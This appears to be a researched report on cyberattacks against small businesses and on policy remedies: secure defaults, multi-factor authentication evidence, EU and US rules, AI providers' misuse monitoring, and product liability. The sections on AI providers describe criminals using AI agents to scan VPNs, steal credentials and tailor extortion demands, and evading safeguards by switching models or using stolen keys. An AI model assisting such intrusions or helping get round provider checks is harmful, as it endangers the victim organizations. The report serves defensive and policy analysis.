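Once inside a device, the attacker copied its configuration file, which held VPN passwords in recoverable form and a map of the network. Those passwords let the attacker log in to the internal network as an employee would. At several organizations, the attacker then took over Active Directory, the Microsoft system that manages a network's user accounts, and copied every credential in it. The attacker also targeted backup servers, as ransomware gangs do before they lock a victim's files, though Amazon does not report that any files were locked.

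The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to write tools and plan attacks. In one case, the attacker gave a model a victim's complete network layout and working passwords, and asked for a step-by-step plan to reach more systems. But the attacker could not adapt when a plan failed. The notes record repeated failures against patched software and closed ports, after which the attacker usually moved on to an easier target.

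AI was probably not essential to the first step, because a simple script can try common passwords on thousands of login pages. It more likely helped afterward, with sorting hundreds of configuration files and deciding what to do in each network. Amazon believes the whole operation would once have needed a larger and more skilled team. Amazon sells some of the security services it recommends, but its main advice is to close the login pages, change the passwords and add a second factor, none of which requires buying anything from Amazon.

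### What is known about the victims

Amazon does not give the victims' sizes, and it counts devices rather than organizations. Some devices were in clusters that suggested a managed service provider or a large organization's network, so the 600 devices may belong to far fewer than 600 organizations. But a single device at a provider could expose many small clients.

Amazon describes the targeting as opportunistic, meaning the attacker took whatever the scan turned up, so the campaign is not evidence that criminals prefer small firms. But an attacker who selects for weak logins will find them at a higher rate among firms where nobody manages security.

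### Why defaults may work where advice has not

Suppose an attacker can try *N* organizations in a month, and a share *w* of them have a weakness the attacker can use. The number of break-ins is *N* × *w*. If *N* is 100,000 and *w* is 0.6%, there are 600 break-ins. If AI raises *N* to a million, there are 6,000, and *w* would have to fall to 0.06% to bring the number back to 600. No customer can control *N*, but manufacturers can reduce *w* for all their customers at once.

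Advice reduces *w* slowly because it doesn't reach most small organizations. DSIT found that only 17% of British businesses had heard of Cyber Essentials, the government-backed certificate for basic security, and 5% held it. Asked where they looked for guidance, 1% named the National Cyber Security Centre. In the previous year, 14% of micro businesses had given staff any security training, compared with 84% of large ones.

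Secure defaults also have an advantage over protecting firms one at a time. The FortiGate attacker moved on from well-defended targets, so a firm that improved its own login security may just have sent the attacker to another firm. A default that protects most firms leaves fewer easy targets for the attacker to move on to.

It is less certain that safer defaults would have stopped this campaign. Amazon does not say whether the devices arrived with their login pages open to the internet or somebody opened them later. An IT supplier might open them to manage a client's firewall from its own office. In that case the product would also have to warn against the change, or require a second factor before allowing it.

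### How much a second factor prevents

Multi-factor authentication is the setting with the best evidence. In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023), Meyer, Burt and colleagues studied work accounts on Microsoft's login service for organizations over five months of 2022. The researchers all worked at Microsoft.

Because many victims change their password and tell nobody, the researchers estimated the number of break-ins with a method that epidemiologists use for behavior people underreport, such as drug use. Specialists checked a set of suspicious accounts by hand and counted the ones that intruders had entered. The researchers then used random samples of all accounts to estimate what share of all break-ins those confirmed cases represented, and divided the confirmed count by that share.

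| Accounts | Confirmed break-ins | Estimated total | Share of accounts entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a second factor | 1,525 | 59,414 | 0.0079% |
| Without | 15,195 | 7,085,925 | 1.0071% |

The risk with a second factor was 99.2% lower (1 − 0.0079 ÷ 1.0071). Sampling error would change that by less than one percentage point. The lack of random assignment is a bigger problem. Organizations that required a second factor probably took other precautions too, and those may account for some of the reduction.

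Another test partly avoids this problem. The team found 7,861 accounts with a second factor where attackers had the password and tried to use it. The second factor stopped 98.6% of these attacks. It failed in 1.66% of cases when the code came by text message, and in about 1% when the user had an authenticator app.

These results are for accounts where somebody had chosen the protection. Google's experience is more relevant to the effect of a default. *Making you safer with 2SV* (Kim, 2022) reports that Google switched on two-step verification for more than 150 million people and that the number of compromised accounts among them fell by 50%. In the post, Google does not state what it compared them with. 9to5Google (2022) reported that the comparison was with people who had not been enrolled. If so, the two groups may not have been alike.

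The 50% and 99% figures measure different things. Google was already asking for extra proof when a login looked suspicious, so the people it enrolled had some protection beforehand. They were also ordinary users of free accounts rather than employees whose administrator had decided to take security seriously. The 50% figure is the safer one for predicting what happens when a provider enrolls people who never asked for it.

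Both studies predate the recent advances in AI, but a password guessed or stolen with AI is no more useful to an attacker than one obtained without it. The FortiGate campaign is more recent evidence of what happens without a second factor, although it has no comparison group.

### An estimate for British firms

In late 2025, 47% of British businesses required two-factor authentication for at least some of their networks or applications, up from 40% a year earlier. Among micro businesses, the share rose from 35% to 43%. DSIT notes that some of the year's improvements in basic security only reversed declines from the year before.

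The other 53% come to about 750,000 businesses, of which about 656,000 are micro-businesses. If these 750,000 businesses have an average of four work accounts each, 3 million accounts have no second factor. At Microsoft's compromise rate of 1.0071% over five months, or about 2.4% a year, about 72,500 of those accounts would be compromised each year.

| Effect of enrollment | Break-ins avoided a year | If one account in five opts out |
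|---|---|---|
| 50%, as at Google | 36,000 | 29,000 |
| 99.2%, as in Microsoft's study | 72,000 | 58,000 |

The starting rate may be too high for these firms. At 2.4% per account, about 9% of firms with four accounts would have at least one compromised each year, yet only 3% of all British businesses reported any cyber crime other than phishing. Some owners won't have noticed an intruder reading their email, and some break-ins that started with phishing may be counted as phishing. If the true rate is a third of Microsoft's, the number of break-ins avoided also falls by two-thirds, to about 10,000 to 12,000 a year using Google's 50%, depending on how many people opt out.

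Even at the low estimate, the change would be well worth making, since a few large providers could make it. But most of the break-ins it prevented would have cost the firm little, and we can't convert the estimate into money saved without knowing what the intruders would have done.

### What European law will require

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires secure default settings in most hardware and software sold in the Union. It came into force in December 2024. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and any flaw in their products that attackers are exploiting, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. The rules on the products themselves, including the one on secure defaults, apply from December 11, 2027.

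From then on, a manufacturer must supply its product in a secure configuration. It must provide security updates and, where appropriate, have them install automatically unless the user opts out. Sorena AI's *EU Cyber Resilience Act FAQ Secure by Default* (2026) calls the exception for tailor-made products narrow. The maximum fine for breaking the core rules is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, according to Orbiq, which sells compliance software.

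These duties would cover a new FortiGate firewall, but they do less to protect the accounts in Microsoft's and Google's studies. The Act requires protection against unauthorized access but does not specifically require a second factor. It also excludes standalone online services, such as webmail, and covers a cloud service mainly when a product needs it to work.

Small manufacturers have the same basic duties as large ones, but they can use simpler technical documentation, and micro and small firms can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline for a first warning. Open-source software is outside the Act if nobody supplies it commercially, so a volunteer can't be fined for giving away code. A company that builds that code into a product it sells is responsible for the product's security. Foundations and similar bodies that support open-source projects for commercial use have lighter duties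 and are exempt from fines.

Many manufacturers may not be ready for the Act. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey by two open-source organizations in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with it, a larger share than the year before. Greenbone sells security products to companies preparing for the Act.

### The American pledge

The United States has relied on persuasion. The *Secure by Design Pledge* from the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sets seven goals for makers of business software, including wider use of multi-factor authentication, fewer default passwords shared by every copy of a product, and easier patching. CISA suggests "seat belt chimes," or repeated reminders, for customers who have not turned on multi-factor authentication.

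A company that signs the pledge promises to make a good-faith effort over the following year. It can choose which products to work on and how to measure progress, and CISA does not check or enforce the results. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the agency had wanted firmer commitments, but executives objected because they feared it was trying to regulate software.

| | Cyber Resilience Act | Secure by Design pledge |
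|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding | Voluntary |
| Products | Most hardware and software sold in the EU | Business software and cloud services |
| Secure defaults | Required from December 2027 | Encouraged |
| Automatic updates | On by default where appropriate | Suggested |
| Products already sold | Mostly exempt | Company decides |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover | None |

The pledge has the advantage of covering the cloud services that the Act mostly leaves out. It began with 68 companies in May 2024 and had 367 by July 2026, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026). The number of signers is a poor measure of safety because they have no common audit or scoring system. Customers can infer little from a company's signature, as Fortinet's case shows. Fortinet was among the companies that reported progress six months after the launch,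 more than a year before the FortiGate break-ins. The break-ins do not prove that it broke its promise, since the devices may have been old or their owners may have changed the settings.

The program has also lost Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who ran it. They left CISA in April 2025, when its acting director said the approach would "evolve." Geller (2026) reported in *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* that in October 2026 the agency was still recovering from major staff cuts.

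In November, the two former officials started a nonprofit to continue the work. In *Introducing the Software Safety Institute*, Zabierek and Lord (2026) argue that the software industry rewards speed over safety and leaves the burden with "the organizations and people least able to carry it." They think customers can't keep up by working harder, though they don't object to advice about patching faster or using AI for defense. They plan to measure software security and to press for incentives that make manufacturers responsible for it.

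### Where defaults stop helping

Old equipment is the most obvious gap. Google could change 150 million existing accounts because it runs the service, but a manufacturer may have no way to change a firewall installed in 2019. European law won't force it to try, because products sold before December 11, 2027 are generally covered only if someone substantially modifies them later, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The duty to report exploited flaws extends to old products, but the duty to fix flaws lasts only for a product's support period. Replacing old equipment can also be expensive. One large British manufacturer told DSIT's interviewers that its machines depended on software too old to meet the Cyber Essentials standard.

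A security feature can't protect customers by default if they have to pay extra for it. CISA's pledge says that multi-factor authentication, activity logs and single sign-on should come at no extra cost. Single sign-on lets staff use one well-protected login for many services, so a firm that can't afford it may have to secure each service separately. If the cheapest plan lacks these features, the firms most likely to go without them are those with nobody to make up for the missing protection.

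Some phishing also gets past a second factor. The criminal sends a link to a false login page that passes everything the victim types to the real site. After the victim enters the password and the code, the real site returns a small file that keeps the user logged in. The false page captures that file, and the criminal can use the account without logging in again. Passkeys and physical security keys prevent this because they work only with the real site's address. According to Kim, almost every phone could already serve as a security key by 2022.

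AI may make this weakness more important. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2019 Google study in which login checks and second factors stopped all automated attacks and 96% of bulk phishing, but only 76% of targeted attacks. If AI lets criminals target everyone individually, more attacks could be targeted ones, of which 24% got through, compared with 4% of bulk phishing. Attacks targeted by AI may not work as well as the targeted attacks in that study, but the difference is a good reason to make passkeys the default instead of text-message codes.

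Other attacks bypass the user's login. A second factor would not have blocked the stolen application credential used in the ConnectWise attack, and it does not fix flaws in the firewall's own software. In Verizon's data, more breaches at smaller firms begin with software flaws than with stolen passwords. Automatic updates help with these flaws only after the vendor releases a patch.

Attackers may also become more persistent. The FortiGate attacker gave up easily because neither they nor the AI services could find another way in, but the agents in the Unit 42 case eight months later took over a company's network. As easy targets become scarcer and AI improves, a closed login page will more often delay attackers than stop them.

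### The cost of extra steps

Customers sometimes have good reasons to turn off security features. A medium-sized transport firm told DSIT that it wanted to be a hard target without making it "more difficult for people to do their jobs." If three receptionists share a mailbox, the login code may go to the phone of the one who is on holiday. An employee who loses a phone can be locked out, and a small firm has no help desk to call. An automatic update can restart a shop's till at lunchtime.

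Kim replies that "higher security doesn't have to mean less convenience," and points to phones that can confirm a login with a tap. Google has an interest in that conclusion, but a rough calculation suggests the design of the check matters a great deal. If four employees each spend 10 seconds on a check twice a day, 225 days a year, the checks take five hours a year and cost £100 at £20 an hour. If they halve a 9% yearly risk of a compromised account, they pay for themselves only if a compromise costs more than about £2,200 on average, which is far more than most incidents in DSIT's survey cost.

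If the service remembers each computer and asks only once a month, the four employees spend eight minutes a year on the check. The cost falls below £3, so the check is worth it if a compromise costs more than about £60. If the yearly risk is 3% instead of 9%, that threshold rises to only about £180. An attacker with a stolen password would usually log in from an unfamiliar computer, which would still trigger the check every time.

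Lockouts and broken updates are harder to prevent by design. Letting customers opt out or postpone an update avoids many of them, and the European rules allow both. Some customers will still need urgent help, such as a bookkeeper locked out on payday. A provider that enrolls millions of small customers by default should expect to pay for that help, because otherwise small firms are left with a new security task in place of the old one.

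## The 2025 extortion campaign run with Claude, and what AI providers can see and stop

Safer default settings leave attackers fewer easy targets. A company that runs an AI model can also notice when a customer is using the model for crime and cut that customer off. Anthropic did this in 2025 to a criminal who was stealing data and blackmailing its owners.

### Seventeen organizations in a month

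Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes how one criminal used Claude Code, an AI agent for programmers, in an extortion campaign. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organizations in the previous month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, religious institutions and government bodies.

The agent scanned thousands of VPN login points, and the criminal attacked those that looked weak. Once inside a network, the agent collected passwords, copied files and sorted them by how the criminal could make money from them. The criminal threatened to publish the copied files, which included patients' records, bank details and social security numbers, but did not lock any files.

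The agent also read the victims' financial accounts to work out how much they could pay. The demands ran from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, with a few higher, and victims had 48 to 72 hours to respond. The ransom notes cited the victim's finances and staff numbers and included threats based on its industry's regulations. Carlini and colleagues had predicted such tailored demands three months earlier.

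Anthropic does not give the victims' sizes. A $75,000 demand equals 60% of annual revenue and more than 12 times the cash reserve of the median firm in JPMorganChase's data, so most victims were probably larger than that firm. They could still have included a clinic or church with 40 staff.

Anthropic banned the accounts, began building an automated check for this kind of activity, and gave partners technical details of the attacks. It did not say how it noticed the campaign, how long that took, or whether it warned the victims. The ban came after all 17 victims had been attacked. If the attacks were evenly spaced, finding the criminal a week sooner would have spared about four of them.

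### From a suspicious request to a ban

Monitoring starts when a customer opens an account. The provider can check the customer's payment details and location. For its most capable models, it can also ask for proof of who the customer is and what the work is for, as Anthropic does in its access program for security professionals.

The next check is the model itself, which developers train to refuse harmful requests. Separate programs called classifiers score requests and answers for signs of misuse. Depending on the score, the provider can let the exchange through, block it, mark the account for review or pass the request to a weaker model. Anthropic chose the last option for some requests when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, as it explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. An honest customer whose question looks dangerous still gets an answer, though it may be worse.

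A single exchange often looks harmless, so investigators also review what an account has done over time. Anthropic also finds misuse through intelligence partners and public sources, according to its *Threat Intelligence* page. If investigators conclude that criminals are using an account, they look for others run by the same people and ban them all together. They then use the findings to improve the classifiers, and may share warning signs, such as the internet addresses the criminals used, with other companies and the authorities.

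An AI provider often sees a crime earlier than anyone else. A bank sees a fraud when the victim pays, but the criminal may have used a model days before to research the firm and draft the fake invoice.

Providers also see more of an AI-run intrusion than of a fraudulent email. An agent that breaks into a network handles the victim's name, passwords and files, so the provider can tell from its records who has been attacked.

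### What the 2026 reports add

Anthropic studied 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It left out banned accounts that lacked enough detail to show the attackers' techniques. Attackers were using AI in the later and more complex stages of their operations. OpenAI counts networks of accounts instead. It disrupted and reported more than 40 between February 2024 and October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). One network can contain many accounts, so the two figures can't be compared.

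Anthropic's newest collection of cases, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers December 2025 to August 2026. Several of the cases resemble the 2025 campaign but reached far more organizations. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Another attack on a software supplier involved thousands of customers. A lone French-speaking activist targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and related organizations, and broke into at least 14 of them.

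OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a group in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to run romance, investment and gambling scams and to pose as police. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. The scammers' messages suggest that they contacted hundreds of people and that some lost thousands of dollars, though OpenAI could not verify the losses.

Google monitors its Gemini models in much the same way, using classifiers and protections inside the model, and it can disable accounts. Google also reports finding a program that exploits a previously unknown software flaw. It believes a criminal developed the program with AI and planned to use it widely. Finding it early may have prevented the attack. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), whose latest edition appeared on November 16, describes attackers moving from simple prompts to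 groups of agents that work on their own.

That change leaves providers less time. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a case from Google's research in which attackers used agents to take over a cloud system and then plan, build and carry out a mass theft of passwords in less than six hours. Detection can take much longer, so a ban is currently more likely to protect a campaign's later victims than its first ones. The French-speaking activist kept going for a month using access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, and one of the ShinyHunters affiliates used a single stolen key for about three weeks.

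### One check for 10,000 firms

Like Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic expects cheaper attacks to make "previously marginal targets viable." If so, many of the new victims will be firms that can't defend themselves. When an AI provider checks how attackers use its models, it protects all of these firms at once, even those that don't know about the check.

Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that a criminal uses an AI agent to attack 10,000 small firms, 100 a day for 100 days, until a patch ends the campaign. The agent breaks into 1% of them, or 100 firms. The firms could each spend $500 a year on protection that stops half of these attacks. Alternatively, the AI provider could spend $50,000 on an investigation with a 50% chance of catching the criminal on day 20.

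A ban on day 20 prevents 80 break-ins if the criminal gives up. If the criminal instead loses ten days and then continues with a weaker model that succeeds half as often, 35 of those 80 still happen. The table allows for the 50% chance that the provider notices nothing.

| | Cost | Break-ins prevented | Cost of preventing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection at every firm | $5 million | 50 | $100,000 |
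| Provider's check, criminal gives up | $50,000 | 40 | $1,250 |
| Provider's check, criminal continues | $50,000 | 22.5 | $2,200 |

The comparison understates the benefit of protecting firms, because a firm's protection works all year against every attacker. With 20 such campaigns a year, protecting the firms prevents 1,000 break-ins at $5,000 each. The provider's checks prevent 450 if the criminals carry on, at $2,200 each, as before. The provider also has to run classifiers on all its honest customers' work. If these campaigns' share of that cost exceeded $1.25 million a year, the provider would lose its advantage in cost per break-in prevented.

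The advantage grows with the number of possible victims. Protecting 100,000 firms costs ten times as much as protecting 10,000, while an investigation costs about the same however many firms are on the criminal's list. The provider can also afford an investigation more easily than a firm with $6,000 in reserve can.

In the example, combining the firms' protection with the provider's check prevents about 61 of the 100 break-ins in each campaign. Firms would need some protection anyway, since a provider can't detect crimes committed without its model, and some crimes, such as the Studco fraud and the Kaseya attack, needed no AI.

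### Where criminals go after a ban

A banned criminal can open another account, switch to a provider with weaker checks or download an open-weight model. Opening another account can be quick. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operator of a research platform that gave scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it, and the operator was back within days. That case did not involve fraud, but nothing suggests that criminals take longer to return.

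The best evidence that attackers move to models with weaker safeguards is the FBI's finding that hackers using ARTEX mostly ran Chinese models, partly because they lacked observable safeguards. Some of the hackers may have used the developers' online services, where the developers could still monitor use and refuse requests. They can't do that with a downloaded copy.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may also use different models at different points in an operation. The developers of a network of fake dating apps used several companies' models. Claude ran more than 4,700 invented personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks, while other companies' models suggested replies for paid staff and made the pictures. Each provider saw only its own part, and no single conversation with Claude revealed the fraud. Anthropic therefore had to share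 what it found with the other companies.

However, criminals evidently still want the closed models. Anthropic describes a market in stolen access to them, which probably wouldn't exist if free models were as useful. One Russian-speaking group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased version of Claude, all of which failed. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes propagandists who probably worked from China and used ChatGPT, which OpenAI found ironic because China's own strategy for such operations emphasizes running Chinese open-weight models locally.

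Checks can also push attackers toward a less capable tool. According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI developer Zhipu tried to train its own model on Claude Fable's answers to hacking problems but gave up because of Fable's safeguards. It then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model, which it judged less well protected. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so it has an interest in this account. If the account is accurate, stricter checks at one company partly moved the problem to a rival and did not protect the stricter company's customers from attacks built with the rival's model.

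Apart from one case of such copying, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved Fable or the more restricted Mythos models. This is encouraging but weak evidence that their safeguards work, because Fable had been public for less than three of the nine months the report covers, and a company can only report the misuse it has found.

Checks on the best models therefore help mostly by delaying criminals. If open-weight models are still less than a year behind the leading closed ones, refusing to help with a new kind of attack gives defenders some months before criminals can run an equally capable model themselves. The gap may shrink if developers of open-weight models can copy abilities from closed ones, and Anthropic warns that a copied model doesn't inherit the original's safeguards.

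A six-month delay helps only if organizations use it to install patches. It is much longer than the 43 days that the median organization in Verizon's data needed, so it could be enough for most patches, but it would not help with a firewall that nobody has updated in five years.

### False alarms and the small security firm

A company that tests its clients' defenses asks a model for many of the same things as a criminal does: a scan of a network, a list of weak passwords, a program that exploits a flaw. The requests may be worded identically. The testing company has its client's consent, but the provider usually can't see the contract.

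Even an accurate classifier will mostly flag honest people, because there are so many more of them. Suppose a provider has a million customers who do programming or security work, of whom 100 are criminals. If its classifier catches 90% of the criminals and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else, it flags 90 criminals and about 1,000 honest customers, so about eleven out of twelve flagged accounts belong to honest customers. Banning every flagged account automatically would do a lot of harm, and having a person review each one would require many reviewers.

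A large security company can survive being blocked by mistake more easily than a small one. It may have a contact at the provider, and it can switch to another model while it appeals. A firm of two testers could miss a deadline and lose the client. The small firm's clients may be small too, since a dental practice is more likely to hire two local specialists than an international consultancy.

Verified access reduces false alarms, but the firm has to apply and show that its work is legitimate. A larger company can give that job to its compliance staff, while a smaller one has to do it in hours it could have billed. A provider could make this fairer by accepting simple evidence from small firms, such as a professional certificate, and by promising to decide appeals within a day or two.

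Anthropic found that classifiers can't prevent harm in biology without also blocking useful research. It concludes that it can safely offer the most advanced biological abilities only to users it trusts. The same reasoning applies to security testing, though restricting access to vetted users would exclude many more small businesses there than it would in biology.

Stricter checks can also hurt firms that are victims themselves. When criminals steal a firm's key to an AI service and use it in an attack, the firm pays for the use and the provider's records show the firm as the user. In a case IT Brief Australia reported in September 2026, an intruder switched on AI services inside a victim's cloud account and requested more computing power for them. A provider that finds misuse under a long-standing customer's key should call the customer before closing the account, because the customer may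 not know the key was stolen.

### What providers read, and who checks their figures

Investigators can't review an account without reading what its owner wrote. For the invented accounting practice with an AI agent in its mailbox, they could also end up reading clients' tax returns. All the provider's customers lose some privacy, while most of the benefit goes to firms that may never use its products.

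Anthropic argues that a provider needs to keep some data to recognize misuse. A paid service that stores no records gives a business more privacy but leaves investigators little to examine if something goes wrong. One compromise is to keep records briefly, have software check them first, and let a person read them only after a serious alarm.

Monitoring can expose people who never chose the provider. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, passed some of its users' requests to Claude without telling them. One user worked at a Chinese technology company and was analyzing internal documents. Anthropic's investigators learned the structure and goals of that company's leading AI program, then Anthropic described the case publicly without naming the company.

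Nearly everything the public knows about monitoring also comes from the providers. Outsiders have confirmed parts of some cases, such as the identities of people behind a Russian propaganda operation, but they can't verify the count of 832 bans because the evidence is in private customer records. The EU's Digital Services Act requires Anthropic to publish reports on enforcement and complaints for some features of Claude.ai, but the company produces those reports itself.

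Providers have reasons to present their monitoring favorably. A long list of bans could mean either that a provider is vigilant or that its service attracts many criminals. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases for its case studies, so they are a poor guide to ordinary misuse. A small firm would most need to know the share of criminal accounts that a provider misses, which can't be worked out from the number of bans.

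An independent auditor could estimate that share. With the provider's permission, the auditor would open test accounts, imitate known kinds of misuse on computers set up for the purpose, and record how many accounts the provider caught and how quickly. The auditor could also include honest security testers to measure false alarms. Only the summary results would need to be public, so criminals would learn little.

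### Which victims get a warning

Providers usually send their findings to other companies and to the authorities. They rarely mention contacting the victims.

| Case | Known or possible victims | Whom the provider says it informed |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion with Claude Code, 2025 | At least 17 organizations | Partners |
| ShinyHunters affiliates, 2026 | Several companies and their customers | Authorities, industry partners and victims |
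| French-speaking activist, 2026 | At least 14 organizations | Authorities and industry partners, where appropriate |
| Cambodian scam group, 2026 | Possibly hundreds of people | Authorities and industry partners |

A provider may have told victims without saying so publicly, and those who had received a ransom note already knew they had been attacked. A warning helps most when a criminal has stolen an organization's password but not yet used it, because the organization can then change the password in a few minutes.

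Even in the ShinyHunters case, Anthropic does not specify which victims it contacted. When data is stolen from a software company, the natural contact is that company, which then has to tell its customers. A small firm among the 200 would rely on its supplier to tell it, as the clients of managed service providers did after the ConnectWise attack.

Contacting each small firm directly would be slow, and many would mistake an unexpected email from an AI company for phishing. They would be more likely to believe their bank or IT supplier, and a national cybersecurity agency might be able to find the right contact. None of these organizations can help unless the provider gives them the victims' names, which it will often have in its records after banning an account used for an AI-run intrusion.

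## The EU product liability law, and whether a small firm can recover its losses

By December 9, 2026, EU countries must apply a new product liability law that covers software and AI. It uses strict liability, so a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defective product even without being careless. The law is generous to victims of insecure software, but it covers almost none of what a small business loses in a cyberattack.

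### When insecure software counts as a defective product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and settles an old argument over whether software is a product by listing it as one. Explanatory paragraphs in the full version of the law, *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), add that this applies whether the software runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud. AI systems count as software, and a company that provides one counts as its manufacturer. The contents of a file, such as an e-book or bare source code, are not a product.

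The directive applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 law unless a software update substantially changes them, in which case they count as new from the date of the change.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take account of cybersecurity rules that bear on safety, so a security flaw can be a defect. A manufacturer can't avoid liability by listing the dangers in the manual. It can also be liable for a danger that appears after the sale if it controls the product's updates and fails to supply one needed for safety.

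Suppose ransomware gets into a family's home backup device through a security flaw and destroys their photographs. If the device was defective, the hacker's role does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The manufacturer may owe less, or nothing, if the family negligently failed to install a patch. No contract can limit what it owes them. If the family has another copy of the photographs, they may have no loss to claim for.

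The family must prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them. If their claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the device broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the family need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. One example the directive gives is having to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The manufacturer can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

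The manufacturer also has a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. AI may weaken this defense. Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in OpenBSD that human reviewers had missed for 27 years. Once manufacturers can use a model that finds such flaws, it is harder for them to argue that a similar flaw was undiscoverable.

Victims' rights will depend partly on where they live. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law by late summer 2026, and Ireland and France had not published drafts. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). A directive binds governments, so a victim in a country that misses the deadline can't rely on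 it directly against a private manufacturer.

### What the law leaves out for a business

Only individuals can claim under the directive, not organizations such as companies, charities or schools. A sole trader can claim, but not for property used exclusively for work, or for any data used for work, even if the data is also used privately. Purely financial losses and breaches of privacy are not grounds for a claim by themselves.

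A hypothetical dental practice with 15 staff shows how much this excludes. Ransomware gets in through a flaw in its remote-access software and locks its patient records. The practice pays no ransom but still loses €80,000.

| Loss | Amount | Covered if a company owns the practice? | Covered if the dentist owns it personally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income lost while closed | €40,000 | No | No |
| Restoring records and systems | €24,000 | No | No |
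| Legal advice and letters to patients | €12,000 | No | No |
| Computers used only at work | €2,500 | No | No |
| Laptop also used at home | €1,500 | No | Yes, if the attack ruined it |

At best, the directive covers less than 2% of the loss. It would exclude even the laptop if the flaw were in software its manufacturer had installed.

The legislators set these limits because they wanted to protect individuals and feared an excessive number of lawsuits over business data. But the directive treats a dental practice like a large company. A large company can negotiate its own terms with a software vendor and doesn't need the protection, while a dental practice buys software on the vendor's terms, much as a consumer does.

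A patient, however, could sue the software maker under the directive if staff missed an allergy because the records were locked and the patient had a reaction. Patients whose records leaked may also claim compensation under data protection law, including from the practice if its security was inadequate. The practice could therefore have to compensate patients after an attack while having no right under the directive to recover its own loss.

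### Five places to look for €80,000

The practice can still rely on ordinary national law and its contracts. Suppose a company owns the practice, which pays its IT supplier €9,000 a year and has cyber insurance with a €5,000 deductible.

| Claim against | Main obstacle | Likely recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Unknown identity | €0 |
| AI model provider | Duty of care, and proof that its model caused the loss | €0 |
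| Software maker | Contract terms, and limits on claims for financial loss | €0 |
| IT supplier | Cap of one year's fees | Up to €9,000 |
| Insurer | Exclusions and security conditions | Up to €75,000 |

The attacker is clearly liable, but the practice has to find someone to sue. Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise attack to a group it knows by a code name. If the police catch the attacker, it may be years later and in a country where an order from the practice's home courts is hard to enforce.

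The practice must find out which model the attacker used, if any, before it can sue the provider. A court is unlikely to order a provider to search its users' records on a guess. The practice might have a better chance if the provider had already banned the account and named the practice as a victim. This is one reason a provider may hesitate to warn victims.

The practice must then show that the provider owed it a duty of care, even though the two had no contract and a criminal caused the harm. Courts are generally reluctant to hold one party liable for another's crime, and in many countries they are even more reluctant when the loss is purely financial. One advantage of having no contract is that the liability limits in the provider's terms, which bind its customers, do not bind the practice.

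Causation may be the hardest part. The practice has to show that the attack would have failed if the provider had taken proper care, and the provider will answer that the criminal could have used another model. Many courts award full damages if the claimant's account is more likely than not to be true, and nothing otherwise. Suppose 100 practices each lose €80,000, or €8 million in total, and each attacker had a 60% chance of succeeding with a different model. The provider's carelessness then caused about 40 of the losses, or €3.2 million, but no practice can show that its own loss was probably one of them, so the provider pays nothing. If the chance were 40%, the provider would be responsible for €4.8 million but would pay the full €8 million. As open-weight models catch up with closed ones, more cases will resemble the first example.

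The software maker is easier to identify, but its contract with the practice probably disclaims most liability. Outside the directive, the practice would usually have to prove that the maker was careless. A flaw alone doesn't prove this, since careful programmers also make mistakes. The case would be stronger if the maker had known about the flaw for months and done nothing, and weaker if the practice hadn't installed an available patch. Once the EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies in full in December 2027, a breach of its security rules might also help show fault.

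The IT supplier has a contract with the practice and a duty to do its job properly. If it promised to install urgent patches within 14 days and took 60, the practice has a good claim, but the cap limits it to 11% of the loss. Removing the cap would not always help. If one mistake by a 12-person supplier cost each of 80 clients €80,000, the total would be €6.4 million. A liability policy that paid out €2 million would give each client €25,000, and the supplier would probably go bankrupt.

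### What insurance covers

Insurance is the practice's best chance because it doesn't require anyone to be at fault. DSIT found that 47% of British businesses, and 55% of those with 10 to 49 staff, had some insurance against cyber risks. The remaining 45% of small firms may include some whose respondent didn't know whether their general policy covered cyber risks. A policy may also cover only part of the loss, paying for specialists to restore the files but not for the income lost meanwhile.

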